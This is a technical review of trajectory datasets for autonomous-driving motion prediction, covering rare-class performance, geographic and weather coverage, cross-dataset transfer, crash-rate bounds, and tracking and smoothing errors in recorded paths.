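A benchmark usually summarises a model's performance in one number, which hardly changes however badly the model predicts a rare class. In the Argoverse 2 clips, for example, Grasselli and colleagues found that passenger cars make up about 98 percent of the cars, buses and motorcycles.

Suppose that a model has a miss rate (the share of road users whose final position it predicts wrongly by more than a set distance) of 0.2 for common classes and 0.4 for rare ones, which make up 2 percent of the scored tracks:

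Pooled miss rate = 0.98 × 0.2 + 0.02 × 0.4 = 0.196 + 0.008 = 0.204

The model fails twice as often on the rare classes as on cars, but halving the miss rate for the rare classes would only improve its score from 0.204 to 0.200. A team could get the same gain by lowering the miss rate for cars from 0.2 to about 0.196, which is probably much easier.

Wilson and colleagues published results by type for a simple baseline that predicts a path by finding similar paths in the training data. The baseline made six guesses for each road user, and a miss means that none of them ended within 2 metres of the true position after six seconds:

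| Type | Road users scored | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle | 8,713 | 0.70 |
| Bus | 439 | 0.73 |
| Pedestrian | 677 | 0.17 |
| Cyclist | 87 | 0.42 |
| Motorcyclist | 39 | 0.61 |
| All | 9,955 | 0.66 |

Cyclists and motorcyclists make up 1.3 percent of the sample. If the baseline had missed every one of them, the overall miss rate would have risen from 0.66 to 0.67. Weighting the five types equally would make the rare ones count for more, but the result would then depend heavily on very few people. With 39 motorcyclists, chance alone could put their measured miss rate anywhere from about 0.46 to 0.76.

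The low miss rate for pedestrians does not mean that they are easy to predict, because at 1.4 metres a second a pedestrian covers only about 8 metres in six seconds, and even a poor guess often ends within 2 metres of the true position. Wilson and colleagues note that a small error for a pedestrian can matter more than a larger one for a vehicle. A 1-metre error can decide whether a model places someone on the kerb or in front of a car.

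### Published results by class

HetroD has enough riders to give a more reliable comparison. Chen, Chang and colleagues trained separate versions of the prediction model MTR on three datasets and tested each on HetroD. They measured error as the distance in metres between the true final position and the model's closest guess, plus a penalty if the model gave that guess a low probability.

| Type | Share of test cases | Trained on Waymo | Trained on SIND | Trained on HetroD |
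|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle | 39.4% | 3.64 | 2.55 | 0.83 |
| Two-wheeler | 51.5% | 8.69 | 4.63 | 1.16 |
| Pedestrian | 9.1% | 2.85 | 1.17 | 0.26 |

Two-wheelers have the largest error in every column. Their error is 2.4 times that of vehicles after training on Waymo, 1.8 times after SIND and 1.4 times after HetroD. Training data with more riders seems to narrow the gap but not close it.

The comparison has weaknesses. The Waymo version of the model was trained on street-level recordings but tested on drone recordings, and it used only 30 percent of the Waymo data. The HetroD version may have benefited from training on recordings from the same sites, since its overall error more than doubled, from 0.44 to 1.17, when Chen, Chang and colleagues tested it on sites left out of the training data.

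Shao and colleagues analysed a different model, trained and tested on SIND, and also found small errors for pedestrians, which they attribute to pedestrians' low speed. SIND labels motorcyclists and cyclists separately, but Shao and colleagues put them in one group, so their results cannot show whether one is harder to predict than the other. The model made larger errors for vehicles that ran a red or yellow light than for those that obeyed the signal.

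Driving software also does worse among riders. Chen, Chang and colleagues tested two rule-based planners, programs that choose the ego vehicle's path, in 4,420 HetroD scenes and compared the results with those from nuPlan scenes. The simpler planner, IDM, caused a collision in 1.6 percent of the nuPlan scenes and 7.4 percent of the HetroD scenes. PDM-Closed, one of the strongest planners on the nuPlan benchmark, caused a collision in 0.6 percent of the nuPlan scenes and 4.0 percent of the HetroD scenes.

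In the HetroD tests, collisions with riders or pedestrians beside the ego vehicle made up about 40 percent of the collisions that IDM caused and 55 percent of those that PDM-Closed caused. Collisions with riders or pedestrians in front made up about a tenth for each. Chen, Chang and colleagues note that standard checks for a collision ahead often miss an overtaking scooter. However, some of the collisions might not have happened on a real street, because the tests used log replay, so a scooter rider could not brake or swerve when the planner moved into their way.

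## Places, weather, darkness and crashes

Most public intersection recordings come from a handful of places. Even within Taiwan, the HetroD model did much worse at sites left out of its training. The public recordings were also made mainly in fair weather, and very few are known to contain a crash.

### Conditions in each dataset

The table lists the conditions that the dataset makers describe, and the labels that let a user select recordings by condition.

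| Dataset | Place | Time of day | Weather | Condition labels in the files |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTERACTION | US, China, Germany, Bulgaria | Rush hours | Not described | Site |
| inD | Aachen, Germany | Good light only | Low wind | Site, time |
| SIND | Tianjin, China | Mornings and afternoons | Sunny, cloudy or after rain | Time, weather |
| SinD 2.0 | Four Chinese cities | Quiet to congested periods | Not described | Site |
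| FLUID | Xuancheng, China | Probably daytime | Clear | Site |
| INT2 | One unnamed city | Rush hour and quieter periods | Not described; almost a year | Rush hour or not |
| DLR Urban Traffic | Braunschweig, Germany | All 24 hours of one Sunday | Dry | Time, weather, road surface |
| Argoverse 2 | Six US cities | Probably varied | A range of seasons | City |
| Waymo Open Motion | Six US cities | Probably varied | Probably varied | None |

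Xu and colleagues give the collection time and weather for every SIND drone recording, so users can find the ones made after rain. But all 23 recordings come from the same 15 days in summer, so a comparison of wet and dry roads would depend on only a few of them. If those few followed the same shower, they are effectively one sample of a wet road.

Wilson and colleagues recorded Argoverse 2 in a range of seasons, so some clips were probably recorded on wet roads or in early darkness. But the files identify only the city, and the motion-forecasting clips contain no camera images that a user could check for puddles or headlights. A developer therefore cannot test whether a model performs worse in the rain, even if the dataset includes rainy clips.

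Rain lengthens braking distance, so drivers have to brake earlier. At 50 km/h, a car that brakes at 7 m/s² stops in about 14 metres. At 4.5 m/s², a plausible figure for a wet road, it needs about 21. A model trained only on dry roads will predict that drivers start braking later than they do in the wet.

Studies that reuse a dataset are also limited by its age and recording conditions. *Safety-oriented pedestrian trajectory prediction at urban intersections using time-to-collision and crossing-zone context*, from September 2026, uses the inD recordings, which Bock and colleagues made between 2017 and 2019 in good light.

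### A full day at one intersection

At the DLR intersection in Braunschweig, Schicktanz and colleagues logged the weather every 10 seconds and the temperature and water film of the road surface every 30 seconds, so a user can look up the state of the road when a driver braked. They warn against applying a road reading to the whole intersection, because the road sensors measure one patch of asphalt in its south-eastern part.

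The weather was mild on the day of data that Schicktanz and colleagues published, so the data can show little about how weather affects driving. The air temperature stayed between 12.9 and 20.2 °C, and visibility dropped only once, to about 13 kilometres for ten minutes. They assume that the road condition had no influence on driving.

The recording is more useful for darkness. It was made the day after the autumn equinox, so roughly half of the 24 hours were dark, and infrared lamps kept the cameras working. There were probably few people about at night, though, since the files contain only 765 pedestrian tracks for the whole day and the busiest hour on the main route began at 14:00.

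Newer releases add little. Li and colleagues describe no rain or night recordings in SinD 2.0. The public dataset from the Braunschweig intersection covers one day, although Schicktanz and colleagues mention research on rare critical situations that used almost half a year of data from there.

### Why thousands of tracks can be one sample

Every driver in SIND faced the same lane widths, two-phase signal and sight lines. An analyst can learn a lot from their tracks about how people differ at this intersection, but nothing about how their behaviour would change with a different layout.

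SinD 2.0 shows how large the differences between sites can be. The median gap that turning drivers accepted was 3.6 seconds in Changchun, 4.6 in Xi'an, 5.1 in Tianjin, and 5.0, 6.4 and 7.55 at the three Chongqing sites. The standard deviation of these six values is 1.4 seconds. Suppose that drivers at any one site also vary, with a standard deviation of 2 seconds, and that an analyst wants the typical accepted gap across intersections of this kind:

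Standard error = √(site variance / number of sites + driver variance / number of turns)

One site, 100 turns: √(1.96 / 1 + 4 / 100) = 1.41 s

One site, 10,000 turns: √(1.96 / 1 + 4 / 10,000) = 1.40 s

Six sites, 100 turns in total: √(1.96 / 6 + 4 / 100) = 0.61 s

Filming a hundred times as many turns at the same place reduces the error by a hundredth of a second, but spreading the original 100 turns over six places more than halves it. This calculation is rough. Li and colleagues chose their sites deliberately, and part of the variation between sites is due to chance because two of the Chongqing sites supplied few accepted gaps.

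With few sites, it is also hard to tell what causes a difference between them. At one Chongqing intersection, the roads meet 12.5 degrees off a right angle, and 54 percent of interaction frames involved three or more road users, the highest share among the six sites studied. Li and colleagues link the angle to these crowded encounters, but the other five sites are within 4 degrees of a right angle, so the link depends heavily on one intersection, which may differ in many other ways. The researchers present their six-site correlations only as descriptive evidence.

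Zhan and colleagues filmed roundabouts with similar give-way rules in the United States, Germany and China so that INTERACTION could be used to compare countries. The dataset has only one such roundabout per country, so an analyst cannot separate national driving habits from the effects of each roundabout's shape. It does not allow even this comparison for ordinary intersections, because all three unsignalised ones are in the United States.

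A newer American recording has the same limit. *Consensus-Aware AV Behavior* (2025) analyses TGSIM Foggy Bottom, a dataset published in January 2025. Its 12 overhead cameras filmed four signalised intersections in Washington, D.C. The files identify automated vehicles, which is rare and useful. However, half of the 28 automated-vehicle tracks are incomplete, and all 28 follow a route of four consecutive left turns, so any finding about how these vehicles behave applies only to those turns.

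### Training in one place and testing in another

Prediction competitions keep their test clips secret so that nobody can train on them, but the clips come from the same dataset as the training data. *Beyond In-Distribution Performance* (2025) argues that a real test of generalisation needs recordings from a different dataset.

Models usually do best on the data they were trained on. *UniTraj* (2024) trained models on nuScenes, Argoverse 2 or the Waymo data and tested each on all three. The prediction model MTR did best on Argoverse 2 clips when trained on Argoverse 2, and significantly worse when trained on either of the other datasets. *Beyond Features* (2025) reported the same pattern for Argoverse 2 and a mostly German dataset that includes rural roads and speeds of up to 150 km/h.

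How well a model transfers also depends on its training data. In *UniTraj*, models trained on the Waymo data transferred best, followed by those trained on Argoverse 2 and then nuScenes. *Towards Generalizable and Interpretable Motion Prediction* (2024) reports that a model trained on Argoverse and tested on INTERACTION had an average error below 0.5 metres and a final error below 1 metre, and that performance fell more when a model was trained on INTERACTION and tested on Argoverse. The paper attributes this to Argoverse covering a wider urban area. Dataset size may also explain these results, since Argoverse and the Waymo data are much larger than the datasets they outperformed.

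*Geographic Diversity Beats Data Volume for Cross-Domain Generalization* (2026) supports the claim in its title with a test of models that learn to anticipate how a traffic scene will develop. The test used 24,988 Argoverse 2 clips that none of the models had seen in training. The paper describes the clips as coming from Miami and Austin, although the dataset covers six cities, so it is unclear how varied the test was.

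A trained model can perform worse than a trivial one when tested in a new place. Grasselli and colleagues trained models on Argoverse 2 and tested them on vehicle movements from Modena, Italy. The table gives the average distance in metres between predicted and true positions after six seconds, with one prediction per vehicle. The constant-velocity rule needs no training. The LSTM is a simple neural network that uses only the vehicle's own past path, and CAMNet, the team's own model, also uses information about nearby vehicles.

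| Model | Argoverse 2 | Modena, no further training | Modena, after extra training there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant velocity | 6.0 | 16.1 | – |
| LSTM | 5.2 | 17.7 | 10.3 |
| CAMNet | 7.8 | 36.9 | 31.7 |

The LSTM predicted trajectories better than a constant-velocity baseline on American data but worse in Modena, until extra training on Modena data put it clearly ahead. The change of country is only one possible cause of the worse result. The Modena data come from position messages that cars broadcast at uneven intervals, and about 98 percent of the scenes contain a single vehicle, so CAMNet has almost no interactions between vehicles to use.

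Further training on a little local data often recovers most of the accuracy a model loses in a new place. *STEP* (2025) found that models trained only on Argoverse 2 did substantially worse on rounD, a drone dataset of German roundabouts, than models trained on rounD. After further training on a small subset of rounD, they matched or sometimes beat the locally trained models. The German–American comparison in *Beyond Features* had a similar result. *STEP* also reports that two models, FJMP and Wayformer, did about equally well on Argoverse 2, but FJMP did much worse than Wayformer when transferred to the roundabouts, so a developer cannot choose a model for a new country from its Argoverse 2 score alone.

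A low error in a new place does not prove good transfer either. Li and colleagues tested a publicly released version of the model QCNet with ten guesses per road user. All ten guesses missed the true final position by more than 2 metres for 11.2 percent of road users in the Chinese dataset SinD 2.0, compared with 34.3 percent in Argoverse 2. Li and colleagues take this as a sign that QCNet generalises well, but the SinD 2.0 test may have been easier, as tests with many slow road users tend to be. Keeping the test clips fixed and changing only the training data can separate the two explanations.

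### Rush hour against quieter periods

Yan, Li and colleagues ran that kind of experiment on INT2. They ranked the scenes by number of interactions and called the top 40 percent rush hour. Most of these fell between 7 and 9 a.m. or between 5 and 8 p.m. They then trained a model called M2I on each group and tested it on both. The figures are final position errors in metres after eight seconds, for predictions that ignore the other road user's response:

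| Predicted road user | Tested on | Trained on the same period | Trained on the other period | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle meeting a vehicle | Rush hour | 4.70 | 4.84 | +3% |
| Vehicle meeting a vehicle | Quieter period | 5.38 | 5.44 | +1% |
| Vehicle meeting a pedestrian | Rush hour | 10.12 | 9.60 | −5% |
| Vehicle meeting a pedestrian | Quieter period | 10.09 | 12.33 | +22% |
| Pedestrian meeting a vehicle | Rush hour | 2.05 | 2.30 | +12% |
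| Pedestrian meeting a vehicle | Quieter period | 2.23 | 2.56 | +15% |

The time of day hardly affected predictions of vehicles interacting with other vehicles. The large loss, 22 percent, came when a model trained on rush hour was used to predict vehicles meeting pedestrians in quieter periods. Yan, Li and colleagues suggest that people drive more aggressively when there is less traffic, so a model trained on rush hour predicts speeds that are too low. When M2I also took the other road user's predicted path into account, that loss shrank to 2 percent, and pedestrians in the quieter period became easier to predict with rush-hour training than without it. Differences of a few percent in either direction could be due to chance.

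Drone footage recorded only at rush hour, as in INTERACTION and VRUD, may be good training data for encounters between cars but poorer data for encounters between cars and pedestrians at other times.

### Crashes, and the rule of three

INTERACTION contains one collision, which Zhan and colleagues describe as slight. It happened at a busy American intersection with stop signs, when a driver leaving a stop sign turned right and touched a car with priority that was also turning right. Zhan and colleagues suggest the first driver expected the other car to go straight. At the same intersection, another driver with priority had to swerve to avoid a car turning left from a stop sign.

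A recording without any crashes might look like evidence that a site is safe. Suppose that crashes happen independently at a constant rate of r per hour. The chance of seeing none in 10 hours is e^(−10r). The 95 percent upper bound is the rate at which that chance falls to 5 percent:

e^(−10r) = 0.05, so 10r = ln 20 ≈ 3

r ≈ 3 / 10 = 0.3 crashes an hour

By the rule of three, when no crashes are observed, the 95% upper bound on the crash rate is about 3 divided by the hours of observation. Ten crash-free hours therefore rule out only rates above about 0.3 an hour, or about 2,600 crashes a year at one intersection, which is far more than any real intersection has.

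The bound is weak compared with official crash statistics. American drivers have one police-reported crash every 533,000 miles, according to the 2024 NHTSA figures given earlier, and the road users in inD covered only about 1,200 miles. If none of them crashed, the upper bound on their crash rate per mile is 3 / 1,200, or one crash every 400 miles, which is about 1,300 times the national rate.

The national rate covers all roads, but crashes cluster at intersections. If half of all crashes happened on 0.5 percent of the miles driven, the rate there would be 100 times the average, or one crash every 5,330 miles. A 1,200-mile recording would still be expected to contain only 0.23 crashes, and it would have an 80 percent chance of containing none. An analyst who found no crashes could not tell whether the place was average or 100 times as dangerous.

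More hours help, but slowly:

| Crash-free hours | Upper bound per hour | Upper bound per intersection per year |
|---|---|---|
| 10 (inD) | 0.3 | 2,600 |
| 100 (more than the eight drone datasets together) | 0.03 | 260 |
| 10,200 (INT2) | 0.0003 | 2.6 |

The bound also applies only to the conditions in the recording, so ten hours of data collected in good light contain no information about crashes on a wet night.

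The one collision in INTERACTION's 16.5 hours is hardly more informative than none, because the 95 percent interval runs from about 13 to 3,000 collisions a year for a continuously recorded site. The team's preference for busy places probably also raises the figure, and police statistics might never include a slight contact like this one.

INT2 is the only one of these recordings long enough to contain several real crashes. If its intersections each have 10 crashes a year, its 10,200 hours should include about 12. Yan, Li and colleagues report an average collision rate of 1.42 percent for road users in the data, ranging from 0.63 to 5.08 percent across the 16 intersections. They offer it as a baseline for software that generates artificial traffic, but do not explain what it is a percentage of. If it is the share of one-minute scenes, INT2 contains about 8,700 collisions, or nearly one an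 hour. If it is the share of tracks, INT2 contains 1.5 million. Neither figure is believable, so most of these collisions must be boxes that overlap in the files although the vehicles never touched, and any real crashes would have to be separated from them.

### Near misses depend on the definition

Near misses are common enough to count, but the counts depend heavily on the rule. Li and colleagues call an encounter safety-critical if its post-encroachment time or its time to collision is below 3 seconds. Chen, Wu and colleagues report the percentage of motor vehicles involved in at least one conflict, using their own time-based measures. The two sets of results put the datasets in a different order:

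| Dataset | Safety-critical events per hour, 3-second rule | Motor vehicles in a conflict |
|---|---|---|
| INTERACTION | 1,524 | 1.8% |
| inD | 160 | 3.7% |
| SIND | 1,120 | 11.8% |
| SinD 2.0 | 1,453 | – |
| FLUID | – | 15.1% |

INTERACTION has the most critical events in the middle column and the lowest share of conflicts in the last column. This is partly because Chen, Wu and colleagues counted only motor vehicles and used a version of INTERACTION already cut into selected scenes for prediction research.

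The 3-second rule is loose enough to flag one event every 2.5 seconds in SinD 2.0, so many of these events must be ordinary driving in dense traffic. Li and colleagues also restricted the count to motor vehicles, cyclists and motorcyclists, so it leaves out cases such as a pedestrian jumping back from a turning car.

### The case for a few busy sites

Zhan and colleagues argue well for choosing recording sites deliberately. At their busiest sites, strongly interacting pairs of vehicles sometimes appeared every few seconds, far more often than at an intersection and hour chosen at random. At the DLR intersection, three of the four left turns have their own green arrow, and most interactions between motor vehicles happened at the fourth. Some routes through the intersection have more than 3,000 tracks and one has only 11. A drone team with a few hours of battery life learns more about how drivers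 negotiate by filming an unprotected left turn than by sampling a city evenly.

The transfer experiments partly support this approach. In *Towards Generalizable and Interpretable Motion Prediction*, a model trained only on roundabout data lost about 5 percent of its performance in other kinds of traffic. If a small local sample is enough to adapt a model, as *STEP* suggests, developers can train it on the general pattern of giving way at a few dense sites and adapt it to other places later.

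But the details of giving way also vary by place. A model trained on the short gaps drivers accept in Changchun would predict many turns in Tianjin that drivers there do not make. Li and colleagues conclude that gap acceptance depends on layout, visibility and room to manoeuvre, and is not a fixed trait of drivers. Data from a few busy sites are therefore enough to study how road users negotiate, but not to estimate how often they negotiate at other sites or how much risk they accept there.

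The argument does not extend to weather, because extra training can adapt a model to rain only if someone has recorded road users in the rain. Filming a busy intersection for more hours adds no such examples if the team films only on dry afternoons.

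## Errors in the recorded motion

Software introduces errors when it turns images or laser scans into paths, and filming in more places and more kinds of weather would not remove them. Researchers usually call the recorded path the "ground truth" and score a prediction by its distance from it. Yao (2026) points out in *Long-term Traffic Scene Prediction via Polynomial Representations in Autonomous Driving* that Argoverse 1, Argoverse 2 and the Waymo data contain only noisy estimates of where road users were, and that none of the three includes figures for the size of the noise. Errors in position are usually small, but the resulting errors in speed and acceleration can be large.

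### How software estimates a path

When a sign or a tree hides someone, the inD and SIND software fills in the missing positions with guesses. A cyclist who brakes behind a tree may therefore appear to ride on at a steady speed.

Visible road users also need correction, because detections jitter from frame to frame. Suppose that the software places a steadily moving car one pixel (4 centimetres) too far forward in a single frame of inD video, filmed at 25 frames a second. Calculating speed and acceleration directly from the positions would give these errors:

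Speed: 0.04 m / 0.04 s = 1 m/s

Acceleration: 2 × 0.04 m / (0.04 s)² = 50 m/s²

The second error, in acceleration, is about five times the acceleration of gravity. Dataset teams therefore smooth their tracks with a motion model, a rule for how a road user can plausibly move from one frame to the next. Bock and colleagues smoothed the inD tracks with a constant-acceleration model. For SIND, Xu and colleagues used a bicycle model for vehicles, which treats a car as having one front and one rear wheel and so stops it from jumping sideways. They modelled pedestrians as points that can move in any direction.

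Xu and colleagues fitted these models with a Rauch-Tung-Striebel (RTS) smoother. On a forward pass through each track, it predicts the next position, then moves the prediction part of the way towards the new detection. On a backward pass, it corrects each estimate using the frames that came later. The result follows the detections more closely when the team assumes less noise in them relative to how much it expects the motion to change. Neither Bock and colleagues nor Xu and colleagues give these two settings.

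In *Offboard 3D Object Detection from Point Cloud Sequences*, Qi, Zhou and colleagues (2021) describe a method of the kind Waymo uses, which also uses later scans. They report that its labels are about as good as those drawn by people. Human labels are a high standard for locating a car, but people also have to estimate its outline from the laser points. Zhang and colleagues worry that the processing suppresses sudden changes, such as delayed starts at a green light, stop-and-go movement in queues and hard braking.

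### How a smoother flattens a sudden brake

Suppose that a car is travelling at 10 m/s (36 km/h) when a pedestrian steps out. The driver brakes at 7 m/s² for half a second, then releases the brake and continues at 6.5 m/s. A simple smoother replaces every position with the average over the surrounding second, half a second on each side. The braking then looks like this:

| Time after the driver starts to brake | Actual braking | Braking after smoothing |
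|---|---|---|
| −0.25 s | 0 | 1.75 m/s² |
| 0.25 s | 7 m/s² | 3.5 m/s² |
| 0.75 s | 0 | 1.75 m/s² |

Smoothing leaves the car's final speed unchanged and keeps its position within 26 centimetres of the true one, but it halves the peak braking. Ivanovic and colleagues count acceleration as harsh above 0.4 g (3.9 m/s²), so this braking would no longer qualify.

In the smoothed track, the car also starts to slow half a second before the driver touched the brake. If the pedestrian stepped out 0.8 seconds before the driver braked, the track would show a reaction time of 0.3 seconds. A model trained on many such tracks could learn to predict early, gentle braking in situations where drivers brake late and hard.

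A smoother with a motion model can do better than a plain average. In inD video, 26 centimetres is more than six pixels, so a smoother that gives the detections enough weight should preserve much of the braking. This is harder when the noise is as large as the movement being preserved.

### How noisy the fleet tracks are

Yao used an RTS smoother to look for errors in tracks that fleets had already published. Yao flagged a vehicle's track if the smoothed path strayed more than 2 metres from the recorded one, or if the vehicle braked harder than 10 m/s² or accelerated faster than 6 m/s². Yao also estimated how much noise remained in the positions. The table gives the results for five-second tracks of the road users whose movements are to be predicted in a benchmark. The last two rows combine two of Yao's noise estimates into a typical error along the line of sight from the ego vehicle.

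| | Argoverse 1 | Argoverse 2 | Waymo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle tracks flagged | 6.81% | 0.86% | 0.05% |
| Cyclist tracks flagged | – | 3.91% | 0.62% |
| Pedestrian tracks flagged | – | 0.76% | 0.07% |
| Typical error, vehicle 20 m away | 24 cm | 8 cm | 3 cm |
| Typical error, vehicle 40 m away | 29 cm | 10 cm | 5 cm |

Waymo's tracks look the cleanest, which Yao attributes to Waymo's offline tracking. But the noise estimate assumes that errors in consecutive frames are unrelated, so a smooth but wrong track, like the one with the flattened brake, would appear nearly free of noise.

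Cyclists have the highest share of flagged tracks in both datasets that include them. Some of the flagged motion may be real, because Yao's limit for cyclist braking is 4 m/s², and a cyclist can brake harder than that in an emergency on a dry road.

Yao's main percentages exclude moments that Waymo marks as having no valid measurement. Such moments occur in about 19 percent of vehicle tracks, 24 percent of cyclist tracks and 32 percent of pedestrian tracks.

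Argoverse 1 also has timing errors. Nearly 23 percent of its tracks depart from the nominal ten positions a second, and some tracks labelled as five seconds long last from 4.81 to 25.64 seconds. Assuming a tenth of a second between rows would give speeds up to five times too high for the longest of these. Wilson and colleagues resampled Argoverse 2 at exactly ten positions a second, but acknowledge that its forecasting data still has "imperfect tracking", comparable to that of the best trackers of the time.

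Tracking software can also mix up road users. In an identity switch, it gives one road user's number to another, so a single track jumps between two people or vehicles. The data for *HERMES* (2026), a model that predicts conflicts at signalised intersections, needed filtering for such reasons, and only 1.3 million of the 13.5 million raw observations from San Marcos passed the quality checks. The filter also removed every pedestrian observation above 3 m/s, which would exclude many people running across the road.

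### Checks on the drone tracks

Ivanovic and colleagues had no true positions to check the datasets against, so they looked for impossible or unlikely events, such as overlapping vehicles, cars off the road and harsh acceleration. These were orders of magnitude rarer in INTERACTION than in the fleet datasets, a difference they attribute to INTERACTION's overhead view. However, its recorded pedestrians sometimes move too fast, possibly because of distortion near the edge of the image.

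The Waymo and Lyft data include vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists with speeds above 60 m/s (216 km/h). The Waymo data also have one of the highest rates of harsh acceleration among the datasets compared, although Zhang and colleagues found too few abrupt decelerations in them. Both findings can be true, since tracking errors can create false harsh events while smoothing removes real ones. Ivanovic and colleagues warn that their method somewhat overstates acceleration.

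*An Automated Analysis Framework for Trajectory Datasets* (Glasmacher, Krajewski and Eckstein, 2022), from the institute that made inD, scores every situation in the dataset by how unusual it is and how strongly road users interact. Of the ten situations with the highest combined score, four came from wrong detections and false collisions. Among the ten most interactive situations, two were false collisions and two were near misses. The software had also tracked a bird as a pedestrian.

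These errors are probably a tiny share of inD's tracks, but they rank at the top of a search for the closest encounters. An analyst who counts near misses in inD without watching the most extreme ones could count as many errors as real events.

Checking a dataset's accuracy requires an outside reference, such as a vehicle that measures its own position. Bock and colleagues report an error of about one pixel for inD but no comparison with such a vehicle, and nobody appears to have published one for INTERACTION either. The FLUID team and others have made such comparisons. For VRUD, Wang and colleagues had an instrumented car chase a soft dummy vehicle, then compared the dummy's speed and its distance from the car with the drone's estimates.

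The way a dataset's tracks are checked determines which errors can be found. *Advanced computer vision for extracting georeferenced vehicle trajectories from drone imagery* (2024) compared drone tracks with the satellite positions of an automated car. The two clocks were not synchronised, so the comparison used the sideways distance between each satellite position and the path the drone recorded for the car. This reveals a track that is too far left or right, but not one that runs slightly ahead of or behind the car, which is the error that matters most for braking.

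*High-Precision Digital Traffic Recording with Multi-LiDAR Infrastructure Sensor Setups* (2020) gives an error budget for tracks from the same drone model that filmed inD. Pixel size and the reference image account for 13.5 centimetres, and imperfect stabilisation adds up to 7 more. Matching the drone's clock to other sensors raises the maximum to 36.5 centimetres. inD did not need clock matching and used a different reference image, so its error may be smaller, but the budget is a reason to treat inD's target of less than 10 centimetres with some caution.

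*Microscopic Calibration and Validation of Car-Following Models* (2014) lists negative speeds, negative gaps between vehicles and sudden sideways jumps in NGSIM, an early American dataset filmed from the tops of buildings. *Spatial-Temporal Deep Embedding for Vehicle Trajectory Reconstruction from High-Angle Video* (2022) found that most of the errors in NGSIM occurred where drivers were changing speed in response to the vehicle ahead.

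### Waymo data against helicopter video of robotaxis

Zhang and colleagues tested whether the Waymo data represents how Waymo's cars drive. In late January 2023, a helicopter with an 8K camera followed driverless taxis through Phoenix and neighbouring Chandler from about 150 metres up. The team flew in clear weather between 11 a.m. and 5 p.m.

The creators of the Phoenix data measured the error in their tracks. Along a 2.2-kilometre stretch of road they chose 40 points, found the video frame in which each vehicle passed them, and compared 60 travelled distances with those in the tracks. The tracks overstated distance along the road by 0.28 metres on average, with a standard deviation of 1.08 metres. The advantage of the Phoenix data is that its errors are known, though they are larger than the noise Yao estimates for Waymo's tracks.

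#### Queues at a green light

The discharge headway is the time between one vehicle and the next as a queue leaves on green. Zhang and colleagues read the Phoenix headways directly from video, to about a tenth of a second, in 30 lanes. For the Waymo data, they used the published tracks in 1,152 lanes. They had no usable signal states, so they started with the second vehicle in each queue. Yan, Liang and colleagues found that most signal states in the Waymo data are missing or unknown.

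| Who follows whom | Phoenix headways | Waymo headways | Clear difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human behind human | 110 | 1,788 | No (p = 0.125) |
| Human behind robotaxi | 10 | 73 | No (p = 0.172) |
| Robotaxi behind human | 7 | 169 | Yes (p < 0.001) |

In Phoenix, robotaxis followed human drivers by about 2 seconds, a shorter headway than any in the Waymo data. But the sample is seven headways from a few queues, too few to show how robotaxis in Phoenix usually start.

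Headways usually shrink towards the back of a queue. The Phoenix sample was too small to compare place by place, so Zhang and colleagues used the earlier camera study by Lin and Thomas. These are the average headways between human drivers, in seconds:

| Place in queue | Lin and Thomas | Waymo data | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.31 | 2.89 | 0.58 |
| 3 | 2.11 | 2.49 | 0.38 |
| 4 | 1.99 | 2.15 | 0.16 |
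| 5 | 1.89 | 2.17 | 0.28 |
| 6 | 1.86 | 2.21 | 0.35 |

The Waymo headways are longer at every queue position, and all five differences are statistically significant. If the sixth-position figures held for the rest of the queue, a lane would release about 1,630 vehicles per hour of green in the Waymo data and 1,940 in the earlier study. An engineer who used the Waymo figure would underestimate the intersection's capacity.

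Part of the gap may come from where the researchers timed the cars. For the Waymo data, Zhang and colleagues used the stop line. In Phoenix they chose another line, because some drivers wait beyond the stop line, and they do not state which line Lin and Thomas used. Suppose that two cars wait with their front bumpers 1 and 8 metres before the stop line. Each accelerates at 2 m/s², and the second starts a second after the first:

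Timed at the stop line: 3.83 − 1.00 = 2.83 s

Timed 3 metres further on: 4.32 − 2.00 = 2.32 s

With these assumed values, moving the line by 3 metres changes the second car's headway by half a second, nearly as much as the difference in the table. The effect is much smaller further back in the queue, so it cannot explain the differences at the fifth and sixth places. Those differences could come from different intersections and drivers, or from the small number of Waymo cars that far back.

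#### Braking to a stop

Zhang and colleagues then looked for cars that braked to a stop behind another car. They required both cars to stay below 1 m/s for at least a second with no more than 4 metres between them, which helps exclude cars that stopped for a light or a pedestrian. They found 775 such segments in the Waymo data and 38 in Phoenix.

To compare the Phoenix and Waymo segments, Zhang and colleagues described each tenth of a second by the gap between the cars, the difference in their speeds and the speed of the following car. They sorted these combinations into 4,096 bins and counted how often one bin led to another in the Waymo segments. From these counts, they calculated how probable each movement in the Phoenix segments was. The average probability was 0.63 for Phoenix and 0.75 for Waymo. In 5 of the 38 Phoenix segments, the typical probability per step was below 0.3, which they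 regard as a poor fit.

This comparison favours the Waymo segments because Zhang and colleagues scored them against a pattern built from those same segments. New recordings of the same cars would probably score lower too. They also spread each Phoenix observation over several bins to allow for measurement error, which can lower its score. Scoring some Waymo segments against a pattern built from the others would have given a fairer baseline.

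#### Error-corrected results and lane changes

Measurement error could make the Phoenix tracks look different from the Waymo tracks, so Zhang and colleagues used simulation-extrapolation (SIMEX). They added more noise of the known kind to the Phoenix tracks, measured how much the difference from the Waymo tracks grew, and extended that trend back to estimate the difference with no noise. To compare two segments, they stretched or compressed them in time until they matched as closely as possible, so that a slightly later reaction would not count as a different manoeuvre.

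After the correction, Phoenix segments were still further from Waymo segments than Waymo segments were from each other, by 0.22 on a standardised scale. The team shuffled the labels 5,000 times and never got a difference that large. They repeated the test on lane changes with a car both ahead and behind in the new lane, using 13 from Phoenix and 200 from Waymo. The difference was 0.18, with a p-value of 0.0086.

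Both p-values probably overstate the certainty. The braking test compared 29,450 pairs of Phoenix and Waymo segments, but each pair uses one of the same 38 Phoenix segments, so a single unusual Phoenix segment affects 775 pairs. Shuffling whole segments, rather than shuffling pairs as though they were independent, would have accounted for this. Zhang and colleagues advise readers to pay more attention to the size of the lane-change difference than to its exact p-value.

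Zhang and colleagues conclude that the Waymo data contains too few sharp decelerations, but neither test directly measures how hard the cars braked. The tests show only that the manoeuvres differ, and a car can differ from the Waymo pattern by braking more gently or leaving a larger gap.

#### What could explain the differences

The Phoenix flights took place years after the Waymo recordings, and the software that drove Waymo's cars was updated in between. One passage in the paper describes the two datasets as coming from the same year, but the recordings in the 2023 Waymo release were made before 2023. The datasets also differ in roads, traffic and recording methods, and Zhang and colleagues write that they cannot attribute the differences they found to one cause.

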